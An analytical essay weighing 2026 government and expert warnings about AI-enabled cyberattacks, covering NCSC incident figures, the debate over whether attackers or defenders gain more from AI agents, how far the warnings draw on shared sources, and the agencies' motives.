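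Horne's 2028 forecast already looks too slow. The PaperCut campaign at the end of the same summer came close to what he described, although PaperCut is current software. By late November the NCSC itself was describing agents that quickly exploited familiar weaknesses.

The Annual Review's figures stop on 31 August, too early to show this change. In the year to that date, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin. The previous review reported 204 nationally significant incidents, so the number fell by about 60 percent unless the agency changed how it counts them. A sceptic could reasonably ask why the most urgent warning yet followed a year with fewer such incidents.

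A fall in serious incidents may not contradict the forecasts, because the count can fall while attackers' tools are improving if defenders have also improved or a few large campaigns have ended. But the count is evidence against the idea that AI had already caused a surge of major attacks in Britain by August. Most of the successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and deceiving staff. Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

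The review's case studies also show hostile intent more clearly than they show AI's effects. Britain and the European Union blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. The attack happened before most of the models in the 2026 tests existed.

An open letter signed by more than 100 people and organisations gives the industry's version of the deadline, a "limited window" for defence. In its December blog, the NCSC cites a lag of four to six months between frontier and open-weight models, which suggests how long that window might be. The agency expects comparable hacking ability to reach open models during 2027. Four to six months after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra would be between March and May. An organisation that takes the median 43 days to install a patch could complete only three or four rounds of updates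 in those four to six months.

### Attackers or defenders

The NCSC has published two views of who benefits from AI. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, wrote that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". In November the Annual Review said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders".

Chismon first argued that AI agents get clearer feedback when attacking than when defending. An attacker's agent gets a signal of success when the exploit works or the malware contacts its server. A defender's agent often has no such signal, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain an unnoticed intruder. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a defensive mistake happens on a live system. A bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff, and a bad firewall rule can stop the business from working.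 Chismon added that some board members would see little difference between such an outage and a real attack.

Suppose an attacker and a defender each have an agent that takes 1,000 actions in a month. The attacker's agent fails 99.5 percent of the time but still breaks in five times, which would delight the attacker. The defender's agent is right 99.5 percent of the time but still makes five mistakes. Any of these might shut down an important system, so the defender might have to switch the agent off.

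A person has to approve many defensive actions, which slows the defence to human speed. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports for analysts, and judging other jobs by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality, while attackers don't need that assurance.

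The Annual Review argues that defenders have an advantage because they own or operate the network. They can add sensors, change the layout and decide what counts as normal behaviour. An intruder has to discover all of this, and one wrong guess can give them away. The Annual Review warns that this advantage "is not a given" and that realising it takes investment and disciplined adoption.

The two views mostly concern different periods, a distinction also found in the National Academies' forecast that attackers will gain first and defenders later. Chismon described what organisations can safely automate now, while the review described what they could achieve if they prepared. The views still conflict somewhat, because the review's word "remain" implies that defenders already have the advantage. Chismon's account is more realistic for a company that has never mapped its own network, because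 such a company cannot use that advantage.

### Whether the warnings are independent

Agreement between observers is stronger evidence when they reach their views independently. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25 percent chance that AI has made serious attacks much more common. Five agencies then say that it has, and each would be three times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. If the agencies reached their views independently, the odds rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and the reader should be almost 99 percent sure. If they all relied on the same study, the odds only triple, and the reader should be 50 percent sure.

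The 2026 warnings lie somewhere between these cases because some of them rely on the same evidence. Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign is widely cited. Bengio and colleagues used it as their example of a real attack in which AI did most of the work. Their report then became a source for others, including *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026. The original evidence behind all three publications is in Anthropic's records of its own users, though a reader might think that three groups had examined the campaign.

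The claim also changed slightly when Bengio and colleagues repeated it. Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 percent covered only the tactical work, but they wrote that the attackers had automated that share of "the effort involved in an intrusion", which sounds like a share of all the work.

AISI's tests are another shared source. The British government's open letter used AISI's estimate of how fast models' hacking ability doubles. The NCSC's blog of 1 December relied on Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI designed with the NCSC. The international report by Bengio and colleagues cited AISI's earlier work, and AISI hosts the secretariat that supports the report. This is a reason to count the letter, the blog and part of the international report as one source on what models can do, although tests by Irregular, Epoch AI and the US government's CAISI broadly support AISI's measurements.

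Other publications also draw on the NCSC's judgements. Bengio and colleagues cited its 2024 assessment, and a briefing from POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, quotes its "almost certainly" sentence from 2025. The NCSC is also one of the six signatories of the Five Eyes statement, so Members of Parliament who read the briefing, the joint statement and the Annual Review would find the NCSC's opinion in all three.

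Companies supply much of the evidence on real attacks. Bengio and colleagues quoted 14 sources in a table of trends in phishing, influence operations, data theft and attack development. Eleven of these sources are companies that sell AI models or security products. All eight sources for data theft and attack development, the two categories closest to the Cambridge warning, are companies. Microsoft's 2025 threat report appears in all four categories. Microsoft sees an enormous number of attacks, but it wrote only that one increase "may reflect" greater use of AI by adversaries.

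Repetition can also spread mistakes. The summary of Bengio and colleagues' chapter on cyberattacks says that one AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in a competition and finished in the top 5 percent of more than 400 mostly human teams. The chapter links the 77 percent to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, but only seven teams reached the final of that challenge, all with AI systems. DARPA credited the seven together with finding 54 of the 70 planted flaws, or 77 percent. The summary appears to combine two competitions and credit one system with the results of seven, an error that later writers will repeat if they quote it.

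*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* draws partly on separate evidence from the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The paper uses records up to the end of August. It rates the evidence for AI-related cyberattacks and fraud as strong, and the evidence for catastrophic risks as limited to tests and expert opinion. However, the OECD finds incidents in news stories, so its count is likely to rise when official warnings lead journalists to cover AI more, even if attackers do nothing different.

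The 2018 Cambridge report and some of the later evidence for its argument come from people who already agreed. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, went on to co-found Anthropic. Allan Dafoe, another co-author, also co-wrote the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, from which Bengio and colleagues adapted their diagram of an attack. This overlap does not make any of the evidence false. Few people understood both AI and computer security in 2018, and many of them have worked on the problem ever since.

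GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber independently examined different traces of the PaperCut campaign, and their accounts agree, which is better support than six agencies signing the same statement. Several laboratories using different tests have also produced evidence that models can carry out much of an attack. Far less independent evidence exists on how much additional harm AI has caused, and the warnings that address more than models' capabilities mostly depend on incident reports that few outsiders can check.

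The NCSC says its assessments combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The classified intelligence could add a good deal. For example, a government that had intercepted hackers' conversations about which models they use would know something no company does. But outsiders cannot tell which judgements rest on classified intelligence and which rest on public reports.

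### Who is warning, and why

The NCSC benefits when people believe its warnings. Martin reported that its Annual Review announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the country's infrastructure and economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. The agency also wanted stronger incentives for software makers even before the latest models appeared. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that companies knew how to build secure products but lacked commercial reasons to do so. The government now plans to consult on making software makers liable for breaches.

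This interest may affect the NCSC's emphasis more than its accuracy. The agency wants companies to replace old systems, so it has good reason to stress that AI exploits old weaknesses. But it also told the public that the attacks were noisy, familiar and nearly all preventable, which an agency interested only in a bigger budget would probably have left out.

American intelligence agencies work amid competition with China. Kozlowskyj expects their assessment to pressure the government to reconsider cuts to research budgets and its investment in AI and chips. According to Martin, China's top intelligence official has raised similar concerns about American models. Each government has an obvious motive to describe the other's AI as dangerous, so it is more credible when it admits a weakness of its own.

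Five of the six officials who signed the Five Eyes statement work for agencies that also break into foreign networks to gather intelligence. Few people know more about what a sophisticated attack requires. They also have good reasons not to publish what they know about how useful AI is for such attacks, which may explain why their statement cites no evidence.

The agencies asked executives to connect fewer systems to the internet, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, control who has access, and rehearse for a break-in. They acknowledged that these actions "are not new". A company that follows the advice will be safer even if the warning is exaggerated, so the agencies could give it without knowing how much AI has increased attacks.

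They did not ask for limits on who can use frontier models. Bengio and colleagues did consider such limits, and warned that broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security. Brundage and colleagues had gone further in 2018, when they asked whether researchers should withhold some of their work. Such measures can hurt people who have done nothing wrong, as the order that cut off Anthropic's models in June did, so they need better evidence than advice to install updates does.

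Even good security advice can carry risks when it demands urgent action. In December the NCSC asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", but the median organisation takes 43 days. Patching that quickly would mean installing many updates with little testing, and by Chismon's own argument a faulty patch can do the same damage as an attack. To decide how much of that risk to accept, a hospital needs an estimate of how likely an attack is, which "a marked rise" does not provide.
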